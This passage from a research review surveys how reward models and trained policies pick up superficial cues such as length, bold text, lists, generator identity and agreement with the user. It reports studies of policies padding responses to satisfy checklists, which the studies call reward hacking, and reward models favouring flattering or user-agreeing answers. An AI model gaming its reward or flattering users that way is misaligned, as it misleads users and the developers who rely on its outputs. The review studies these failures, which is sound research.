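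The correlation between length and reward also depends on which responses are compared. When Fein and colleagues compared responses across all the prompts in a benchmark, the correlations for the four newer models were higher, between 0.27 and 0.47. This may partly reflect differences between prompts, for example if those that call for long responses also tend to get high scores. Training changes a policy's responses but not its prompts, so the correlation among responses to the same prompt is a better guide to what the policy will learn.

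A newer base model doesn't remove length bias unless the data or the training method also changes. Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs, and both models ranked about 81% of those pairs correctly. When the chosen response was shorter, accuracy fell to 57% for the Qwen model and 48% for the Gemma model.

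Some of this difference could arise without a shortcut. If longer responses are usually better, the two responses may be closer in quality in pairs where the shorter one wins. But that should only lower accuracy towards 50%, not below it, so the Gemma model probably does rely on length.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve relating score to length. The score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A policy that starts with short replies can therefore raise its score most by lengthening them. The linear reward used earlier exaggerates the incentive to lengthen replies that are already long.

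### Policies trained on checklists

Policies can also learn to write more when their reward doesn't come from preference pairs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training in which the reward depends on how many checklist items a response satisfies. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, it rose from 2,067 to 3,444.

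Longer responses satisfied more of the checklist items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with items that required something to be absent. These correlations don't prove that the checklist caused the growth in length, but the explanation is plausible because each added sentence is another chance to satisfy an item. Easy negatives are therefore probably not the only source of long responses. Longer responses also make more factual claims, any of which may be wrong.

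## Audits of trained reward models: wide-margin pairs, model identity and formatting

Singhal and colleagues linked length to a reward model's confidence, but the hypothesis is about pairs in which people consider one response much better than the other. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) could study such pairs directly in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* because users had rated each response in one of their datasets from 1 to 100. The difference between two ratings, which they call the user margin, measures how much better the user considered one response than the other.

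### Memorization in 25 retrained models

Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models of the same kind, each on a different subset of the data. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. They divided the data by user, so each model's held-out pairs came from users absent from its training data.

For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two groups of models gave to the chosen response:

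$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{trained on the pair}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

Here $p$ is that probability, and the difference is called counterfactual memorization, or memorization for short. If the two averages are 0.90 and 0.30, memorization is 0.60, and the models rank the pair correctly only because they learned its label. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, memorization is 0.02, because the models learned enough from the other pairs to rank this one.

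They used two datasets:

- PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users. At the start of each conversation, a user rated up to four responses from a pool of 21 generators. The generator that won then wrote both responses in each later turn.
- COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in the English-language part that the researchers used. A single generator wrote four responses to each prompt, and the user picked the best. Because there were no ratings, the researchers estimated the margin from how often other users chose the same responses.

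They described the responses with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether the response complied with the request, and added information about the users and generators. A small neural network then used the features to predict how well the reward models did on each pair. The table shows how much some groups of features contributed to these predictions on average, in either direction.

| Dataset and feature group | Pairs in training | Held-out pairs | Memorization |
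|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: generator | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: user margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| COMMUNITY: user margin | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| COMMUNITY: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

### Wide margins

In PRISM, the reward models did steadily better on pairs they had trained on as the user margin grew. On held-out pairs, the margin made almost no difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that a good reward model would learn general rules that cover the obvious cases and memorize only the subtle or controversial ones.

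This finding only partly supports the hypothesis. It suggests that much of what the models learned from wide-margin pairs did not carry over to new ones. But a wide margin helped the models little on pairs they had not seen, so a pair that is clear-cut for a user is not always easy for a reward model. Wide-margin pairs could still be easier overall if they also differ more in length or generator, because the analysis attributes the effects of those differences to other features.

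The training method may explain some of the PRISM result. The loss included the user margin, a technique from Llama 2, whose developers found that it made reward models more accurate on clearly different responses and less accurate on similar ones. The COMMUNITY models didn't include the margin in their loss, and it was still the strongest predictor of how well they did on their training pairs, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. However, a wide margin in COMMUNITY means that users agreed with each other, not that any one of them had a strong preference.

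The researchers also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after the first. By the third pass it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorization.

### Generators and recruitment

In PRISM, the generator was the strongest predictor. The reward models never received the generators' names, so they must have responded to differences in the text. They favoured much the same generators as the users, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85 between average user ratings and average reward scores.

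A generator that people usually prefer probably writes better responses, so favouring it is a reasonable guess, except when its response is the worse one. On such pairs, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they had not, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions. They also did worse when the same generator wrote both responses.

COMMUNITY has only one generator, but the way its developers recruited users may have affected the data in a similar way. The reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and they suspect that recruitment explains the gap. However, education and recruitment overlap almost completely, so the data can't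 separate their effects.

### Length and compliance

Length and complexity influenced the models' rankings of held-out pairs at least twice as much as their rankings of training pairs. The models ranked unseen pairs well when the chosen response was longer or more complex, and poorly when it was shorter or simpler. Training on these harder pairs partly corrected the errors. Similarly, the models readily favoured responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases in which the user preferred a refusal.

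Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization. A separate analysis of PRISM had similar results, using features found in the responses' vectors instead of starting from a list. Where memorization was highest, the chosen response was often very short, sometimes a single word.

The same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where one generator wrote everything, so a reward model can come to rely on length without differences between generators.

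These results don't show that wide-margin pairs cause the reliance on length. The analysis estimates the contributions of margin and length separately, and the researchers never trained a reward model without the wide-margin pairs. If users liked longer responses slightly more at every margin, a model could learn to favour length from all the pairs equally. The estimates for held-out pairs are also noisy, because each averages only five models. Those models had only 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

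### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than quality because researchers can often remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formats in existing preference data. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, 38.8% of the preferred responses contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred responses and 4.5% of the others. The gap for bold text was much wider on the AlpacaEval benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, at 42.8% compared with 16.8%.

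These counts have the same weakness as the generator result. If better chatbots also use more bold text, preferred responses will contain more of it even if nobody cares about bold. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed each format from responses that used it, which gave them 200 pairs per format, with the same content in both versions. The table shows how often some of the preference models they tested favoured the formatted version, counting a tie as half.

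| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Zephyr (trained with DPO) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

The biases vary a lot between models. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce several other biases. That training weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

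The percentages show how consistent a preference is, not how strong. If bold text always added a tiny amount to the score, the formatted version would win every time here, yet bold would almost never outweigh a real difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues report that the effect was sometimes large enough for GPT-4, acting as a judge, to prefer a worse answer with bold text to a better one without it.

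They also tested how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with pairs from UltraFeedback whose quality scores differed by more than 1 point, and removed every pair that contained the format. Then they added a few pairs whose responses differed only in the format, and labelled the formatted response as chosen.

| Share of added pairs | Favours list | Favours bold |
|---|---|---|
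| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs. This result fits the hypothesis poorly, because the responses in the added pairs are equally good and nearly identical, the opposite of wide-gap pairs. The linear reward model from earlier explains why these pairs have such a strong effect. When the responses differ only in format, the format coefficient receives the whole gradient, because no difference in quality can account for the label.

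The experiment also removed everything that might have counteracted the bias. In an ordinary dataset, some rejected responses contain lists too, and each of those pairs would lower the coefficient. The result therefore shows how little data is enough to create the bias when nothing counteracts it, but is weaker evidence of how strong the bias would be in ordinary data.

Policies trained with these reward models used more formatting. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B, paired the responses that each reward model scored highest and lowest, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The policy already used lists and bold text often, and training with any of the four reward models increased both, even with the one trained without formatted responses. In a second experiment, the policy used less formatting at the start. Repeated rounds of DPO increased it more than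 a single round did, and so did PPO. Both methods keep scoring the policy's newest responses, so a policy that starts to use more lists soon gets more reward for them.

### Other biases in recent reward models

Superficial features other than formatting and length also affect scores. Fein and colleagues ran several more tests on the five reward models they had tested with padded maths solutions. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, although the hedged one was more honest.

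All five also tended to favor answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models favored the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the four recent models, was close to it at 58%. Both tests change something irrelevant while the correct answer stays the same, so the results are good evidence that the reward models make mistakes.

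Their test of writing style is less conclusive. They took 4,800 responses by 24 generators and calculated how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others. Responses typical of a given model tended to get slightly higher or lower rewards, depending on the model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 would mean that style accounts for about 9% of the variation in the responses' ranks. They did not control for quality, so responses typical of a good model could score higher because they are better.

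### A benchmark that length and generator can match

Style is hardest to separate from quality when every pair compares outputs from two different generators. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined such a dataset, EmoPrefer-V2. Annotators watched a video clip and chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it, each written by a different one of seven generators.

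Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from only the descriptions' lengths and the names of their generators. They compared it with 7-billion-parameter language models that they had trained as judges. They scored both by weighted F1, which is similar to accuracy.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs won by the usually weaker generator |
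|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge that reads the descriptions | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge that also gets video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The regression did almost as well as the judges, and the generator mattered far more than length. The judges didn't receive the generators' names, but these could have been inferred from the text, since a simple classifier identified the generator from the words of a description 99.5% of the time. Giving one of the two judges access to the video and sound made no detectable difference, although the task was to describe what they contained.

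This doesn't prove that the judges relied on the generator's identity. When Yang and colleagues swapped the generators' names, 45% of the regression's decisions changed, but that test shows only that the regression uses the names. The last column, which covers pairs where the annotator preferred the generator that usually loses, is better evidence about the judges. The trained judges sided with the usual winner on 63% to 80% of these pairs.

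Even a perfect judge would fairly often side with the usually stronger generator in pairs where the label favours the other one, because selecting such pairs also selects labelling mistakes. Suppose the usually stronger generator wrote the better description in 80% of all pairs, and annotators mislabel a quarter of pairs at random. The stronger generator then wins 65% of the labels, close to the 66% that Yang and colleagues found. Of the 35% of pairs that it loses, 20 points are mislabelled and 15 are labelled correctly, so a perfect judge would side with it in 57% of them. The observed 63% to 80% is higher. This suggests some reliance on the generator's identity, but much less than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

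Other tests that select pairs by their labels have the same problem. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, tests reward models for bias on pairs in which people preferred one response even though the other was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much formatting. Some of these pairs will also be labelling mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also trained a judge whose score had to be uncorrelated with length and with how often each generator wins. Its result fell to 50.5, about chance. They acknowledge that this constraint may have removed real differences in quality along with the style. The result was 64.3 for a judge that never trained on these labels, so the preference for certain generators can't come only from these preference pairs.

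### Preferences that survive a paraphrase

By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used one generator to write both responses in all 2,830 pairs. The researchers gave it a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer when it wrote the chosen response, and told it to avoid those things when it wrote the rejected one. Human annotators rated how well each response met the user's wishes, averaging about 4.9 out of 5 for the chosen responses and 1.5 for the rejected ones. Both kinds scored above 4.5 for factual accuracy, so the gap within these pairs is wide by one user's standard but small by more general standards.

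Reward models with no information about the user still picked the chosen response up to 76% of the time. To test whether the reward models relied on style, Ma and colleagues had another model reword every response while keeping its meaning. Across six reward models, average accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models' choices did not depend on particular words or phrases.

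They also trained classifiers that could use only style. One counted common function words such as "the" and "of", and the other used simple measures such as length and punctuation. Their accuracy ranged from 61% to 65%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the benchmark contains no stylistic shortcut that a model could exploit. That seems too strong, because chance is 50% and the six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% in the rewording test. The classifiers' accuracy shows that some stylistic difference exists, but not that the reward models used it, since the classifiers had trained on the benchmark's own labels. A reworded response can also keep its length and the order of its points.

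The reward models may also have succeeded by choosing responses that most people would prefer. Annotators rated the rejected responses somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0, and some users' wishes, such as practical advice, are widely shared. The benchmark shows that reward models can judge some wide-gap pairs without depending on exact wording. Because the models were not trained on these pairs, the benchmark can't show what they would learn from them.

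### From correlation to reliance

A model may not use every predictive cue in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this with text classifiers, which are easier to study than reward models. They searched the training data for simple patterns that predicted the label. Then they edited each pattern out of real examples without changing the meaning and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

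One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that predicted the label, and RoBERTa relied on six, although both classifiers had trained on the same data. The pattern that neither relied on was a strong predictor, with the odds of a contradiction ten times higher when it was present. On film reviews, BERT did not rely individually on any of the 13 tested words and phrases that predicted whether a review was positive.

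Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found that length and formatting predicted many of its labels. They did not test any reward models on these patterns, so this result shows only that a shortcut is available.

Editing a response is therefore a better test than correlation, but its reliability depends on the quality of the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that an edit can't keep everything else about a text the same. Shortening an answer, for example, usually removes some information. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which uses rewrites to test what a reward model responds to, reports that simple rewriting was better at adding a feature than at removing one. One AI judge gave those rewrites an average of 9.4 out of 10 for additions and 8.0 for removals, while a more careful procedure scored above 9 for both.

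Even a perfect edit shows only what a trained reward model relies on, not which training pairs caused that reliance. To find that out, researchers have to change the pairs and retrain the model.

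## Experiments that change which models write the two responses

If a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one, the chosen responses will be better on average, and nobody has to compare them. But any other difference between the two models, such as a habit of using bullet points, will also predict the label. Experiments with such pairs have produced both very good and very poor results.

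### The case for a strong and a weak generator

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if neither is better than what it already writes. Training the model to imitate such responses, as supervised fine-tuning does, should not help and may do harm.

They first tested this with a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training with DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings in both responses barely changed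 it.

The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk from surface cues. The responses differed by a single heading, but the policy went far beyond anything in its training data. If two generators consistently format their answers differently, a policy could exaggerate that difference too.

The largest test used Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. Its preference data come from a pool of strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. It reached 63.4 after training on the new pairs and 63.0 after training on the original data, although the 3B model that wrote the chosen responses scored 57.5. On a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, training on pairs from the same two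 Qwen models raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. The researchers suspect this happened because both responses were much better than the trained model's own, and DPO made both less likely.

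In another test, they had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. It preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, so the generator no longer predicted the label in every pair. If relying on the generators' habits as a shortcut had hurt the policy, the new labels should have helped, but the average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the original labels. GPT-4o's preference for long answers may have offset some of the benefit, since the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per response on one benchmark.

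### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for linear classifiers. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a less accurate teacher. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse one, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their unit vectors that are perpendicular to the correct direction. The student can improve if

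$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \, \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal from the difference in accuracy. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own errors. In many dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to satisfy the condition.

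The student also has to stop at the right time, because training moves it along the difference between the two teachers, and most of that difference is error. In a calculation from this setup, assuming exact gradients and a very large number of dimensions, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to only about 80.2% at the best stopping point and falls to about 57% with unlimited training. Language models are far more complicated, but the example shows how the same pairs can help or harm depending on how long and how fast a model trains.

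Developers have adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes 200,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate the 32B model's responses made it worse. But DPO on the pairs raised the 7B version's score on a competition maths benchmark from 69.6 to 74.6 and on a coding benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1, though its score on another maths benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, likewise found that science and coding results improved steadily as the gap widened between the models writing the two responses.

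### How a habit predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a fixed pair of generators adds a systematic bias that the hypothesis overlooks. They calculate how well a single feature, such as the presence of bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one.

Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have the feature, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected generator. Someone who can see only this feature guesses that the response with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. If the generators write independently, the guess is right with probability

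$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the rejected generator uses the feature more often, the better strategy is to guess the response without it. The feature's accuracy is therefore

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the chosen generator uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the rejected one in 30%. Only the chosen response has bullets in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The remaining 38% are ties. Picking the response with bullets, and flipping a coin on ties, is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

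A larger dataset doesn't reduce this figure, because the 80% and 30% rates depend on the two generators. More prompts only bring the measured accuracy closer to 75%. Combining weak cues raises the accuracy. If the generators differed by the same amount on ten independent features, counting the features in each response would identify the chosen one in more than 99% of pairs.

The overall rates can hide a shortcut. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullets in 80% of chat answers and 30% of maths answers, while the rejected generator uses them in 30% of chat answers and 80% of maths answers. With equal numbers of chat and maths prompts, both generators use bullets 55% of the time, and the formula gives 50%. But a model can distinguish maths from chat using the prompt, and within each subject, whether a response has bullets predicts the label with 75% accuracy.

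A pool of generators weakens the cue because the same model can write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another. The formula then uses the average of $p_c - p_r$ over all pairs, in which positive and negative differences cancel. For example, the generator that uses bullets 80% of the time might always be paired with one that uses them 30% of the time. If the first generator writes the chosen response in 60% of pairs and the rejected one in 40%, the average difference is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the accuracy falls to 55%.

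The cue disappears completely only if the labeler judges only quality and quality is uncorrelated with the feature. AI judges often fail the first condition, as the earlier results on bold text showed. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that the second can fail too, for example if better models tend to write longer answers.

### Single pairs compared with a pool and a judge

To test the theory, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model. In the original data, many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. The researchers kept the prompts, had two models from one family write new responses, and labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained OLMo2-1B and several other models with DPO.

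The table shows how often the chosen response was longer, and how much average benchmark scores changed after training. The last column is the mean for four other trained models: Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B, Qwen1.5-4B and Mistral-7B.

| Source of the chosen and rejected responses | Chosen is longer | OLMo2-1B | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool and judge | 55.25% | +4.80 | +2.54 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 81.66% | +0.46 | +0.02 |
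| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81.49% | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 86.96% | −0.53 | +0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 47.72% | −0.88 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 43.84% | −0.44 | +0.95 |

OLMo2-1B lost an average of 0.14 points across the five pairs of generators, compared with a gain of 4.80 from the original data. Each of the four other models also did worse, on average, with a single pair than with the original data.

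The Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs have a much larger length imbalance than any of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, where the highest figure was 63.1%. But length can't be the main explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no imbalance and still did much worse than the original data. The Gemma 2 pair, which has the largest imbalance, also did better than either Qwen3 pair for the four other models. Curci and colleagues also used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, which reduces the incentive to write more.

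They therefore looked for differences in formatting. On school maths problems, they recorded 11 features of each response, such as bold text, numbered lists and a row of hash marks before the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% means no separation. The AUROC was 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be. These features contain no information about whether the answer is correct. Curci and colleagues give no matching figure for the original pool of data, so the test shows that a shortcut was available in the single pairs but not how much stronger it was there than in the pool.

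The policies did fit the single pairs more easily. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the chosen response, was about 27% higher on them. Because benchmark scores did not improve, Curci and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as a sign of reward hacking. They reason that the quality difference was the same in both settings, so only extra cues could make the labels easier to predict. However, they had replaced all the responses, so the quality difference probably changed as well. A judge's labels are also less consistent than labels from a rule based on model size, and this inconsistency would limit accuracy on the original data even for a policy that used no shortcuts.

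Training on single pairs was also sensitive to the learning rate. Higher rates badly damaged the models, so the researchers also tried lower ones to make the comparison fairer. Some of the near-zero changes in the table may therefore come from models that training hardly altered. The linear student above shows a similar pattern, improving slightly at first and then getting much worse.

None of this proves that style caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues did not change the style of the responses and retrain, because the relevant features vary by subject and could not all be listed in advance. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters. The original data also had a judge, which could catch cases where the smaller model wrote the better response, so the gap between +4.80 and −0.14 is not due only to the number of generators.

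These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched two datasets of the same kind with a single pair of Qwen 2.5 generators. Curci and colleagues did not test that pair, and most of the models they trained were smaller. The Qwen 2.5 pair may have had a weaker length cue. Its chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and its rejected ones 777, though Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A few such responses could raise the rejected average even if the chosen response was usually longer. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that reached the limit. Training OLMo2-1B on the Qwen 2.5 pair's responses would show whether the generators or the trained model explain the disagreement.

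### Adding generators without a judge

Curci and colleagues built pairs from nine generators, again without a judge, to separate the effect of diversity from that of the judge. They ranked the generators on three benchmarks and divided them into high, middle and low tiers. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew one generator from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. They also tried a smaller pool, with seven of the eight generators from the earlier experiments.

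| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original pool and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators worked better than using single pairs for three of the four models. The exception was Mistral-7B, which gained only 0.52 points even from the original data, so there was little improvement to recover. It was also one of the nine generators, so some of the rejected responses were its own. On average, using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and the original data.

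Nearly all of this improvement came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On the other six benchmarks, the four models gained an average of 0.1 points with nine generators, 0.2 with single pairs and 1.4 with the original data. Diversity therefore seems to have improved little besides instruction following.

The test may also understate how much a pool of generators can help. High-tier models always wrote the chosen response and low-tier models always wrote the rejected one, so only the middle tier appeared on both sides. A policy that could recognise all nine generators could still predict every label. However, the nine-generator data also changed which models wrote the responses and how far apart they were in ability, so some of the gain may not come from diversity.

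### Safety training

The choice of generators had a much larger effect in a study of safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, but with responses from different sources. They then gave each model 100 requests meant to elicit harmful answers and counted how often GPT-4o gave the response its highest score for harmfulness. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

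| Chosen and rejected responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response; the trained model's own | 53% |
| The dataset's human-preferred response; the trained model's own | 51% |
| A larger model's response; the trained model's own | 47% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 39% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 25% |
| The dataset's original pairs with human labels | 22% |
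| Best and worst of the trained model's own responses | 10% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. Pairs from the trained model's own responses gave the safest results for all six models, followed by the pools and then by the fixed pairings. Curci and colleagues' formula would lead us to expect this order. When one generator writes both responses, $p_c$ and $p_r$ start out equal, and a feature can predict the label only if the reward model gives higher scores to responses that have it.

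When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned stylistic differences instead of safety. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to performance on general benchmarks.

They could not identify the cue. For the pairs with a human-preferred response, they equalised the average lengths, removed formatting marks, and kept only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The rates of harmful responses were 49%, 60% and 53% respectively, compared with 51% before. With only 100 requests, none of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. The cue may have been subtler, or the problem may not have been a surface cue at all. GPT-4o's response may often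 have been no safer than the trained model's own, in which case the pair could not teach the model to be safer. The reward model, by contrast, chose responses specifically for safety.

Geng and colleagues' results show that labelling responses by model size can teach the wrong behaviour. Qwen 2.5 3B resists attempts to talk it into harmful answers less well than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. After training on pairs that favoured the 3B model's responses, the Tülu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. The larger model was better on most benchmarks, but the Tülu model learned from all the differences between the two, including the larger model's weaknesses.

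### Human and model authors

A person can also write one response and a model the other. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained reward models to score descriptions of images. They kept a vision-language model fixed and trained only a small scoring layer, with 2,048 weights in the smallest version. In their main method, the chosen response is a caption written by a person and the rejected response is usually an edited copy, for example with a red fence changed to a blue one. Most of these edits keep the author, style and length the same.

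A separate test used the human caption as the chosen response and a model's caption of the same image as the rejected one. The reward model trained on these pairs ranked 36.0% of pairs correctly on a benchmark where chance is 50%. When it picked the best of 16 captions written by a model, its choice mentioned an object that wasn't in the image 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 37% to 41% for a random choice.

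Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell human-written text from model-written text. This skill didn't help on the benchmark, where models wrote both responses in each pair, and it happened to favour the worse response. A control supports their explanation. When they used the model's own caption as the chosen response and an edited copy as the rejected one, accuracy was 68.9%, about the same as with edited human captions. Model-written training text therefore did not reduce accuracy when it appeared in both the chosen and rejected responses.

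They also tried a very easy negative, the caption of a different image, and trained the whole network, not just the scoring layer. The model ranked 99% of the training pairs correctly but scored 55.9% on the benchmark, compared with 58.2% for edited captions and 56.3% for the untrained model. On a group of benchmark pairs where length strongly affects the ranking, it scored 22.4%, compared with 45.1% for edited captions. Off-topic responses made Singhal and colleagues' reward models depend less on length, but those responses were likely to be long, so learning to reject them would also discourage a preference for length. Mismatched captions don't have this effect, so a model can reject them by topic and still keep whatever preference for length or style the other differences between the captions encourage.

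## Experiments that change the size of the quality gap

A developer with a pool of scored responses can pair the best with the worst, or pair two that are almost equally good. If wide-gap pairs act as easy negatives, a model should learn more about quality from the closer pairs. Several experiments have found the opposite. Others have found that close pairs work better, although in some of these the paired responses are similar in wording and may still differ widely in quality.

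### Results that favour wide gaps

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It assumes access to an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the true quality of a response, and counts a pair as easier when the gap between its two scores is wider. Wider gaps gave better results for reward models, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The effect was stronger with smaller base models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset.

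In ordinary data, close pairs may do badly simply because more of their labels are wrong. When an oracle decides the labels, they are equally accurate for close and wide pairs, so label errors can't explain the whole advantage of wide pairs. Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage also persisted with noisy reward estimates.

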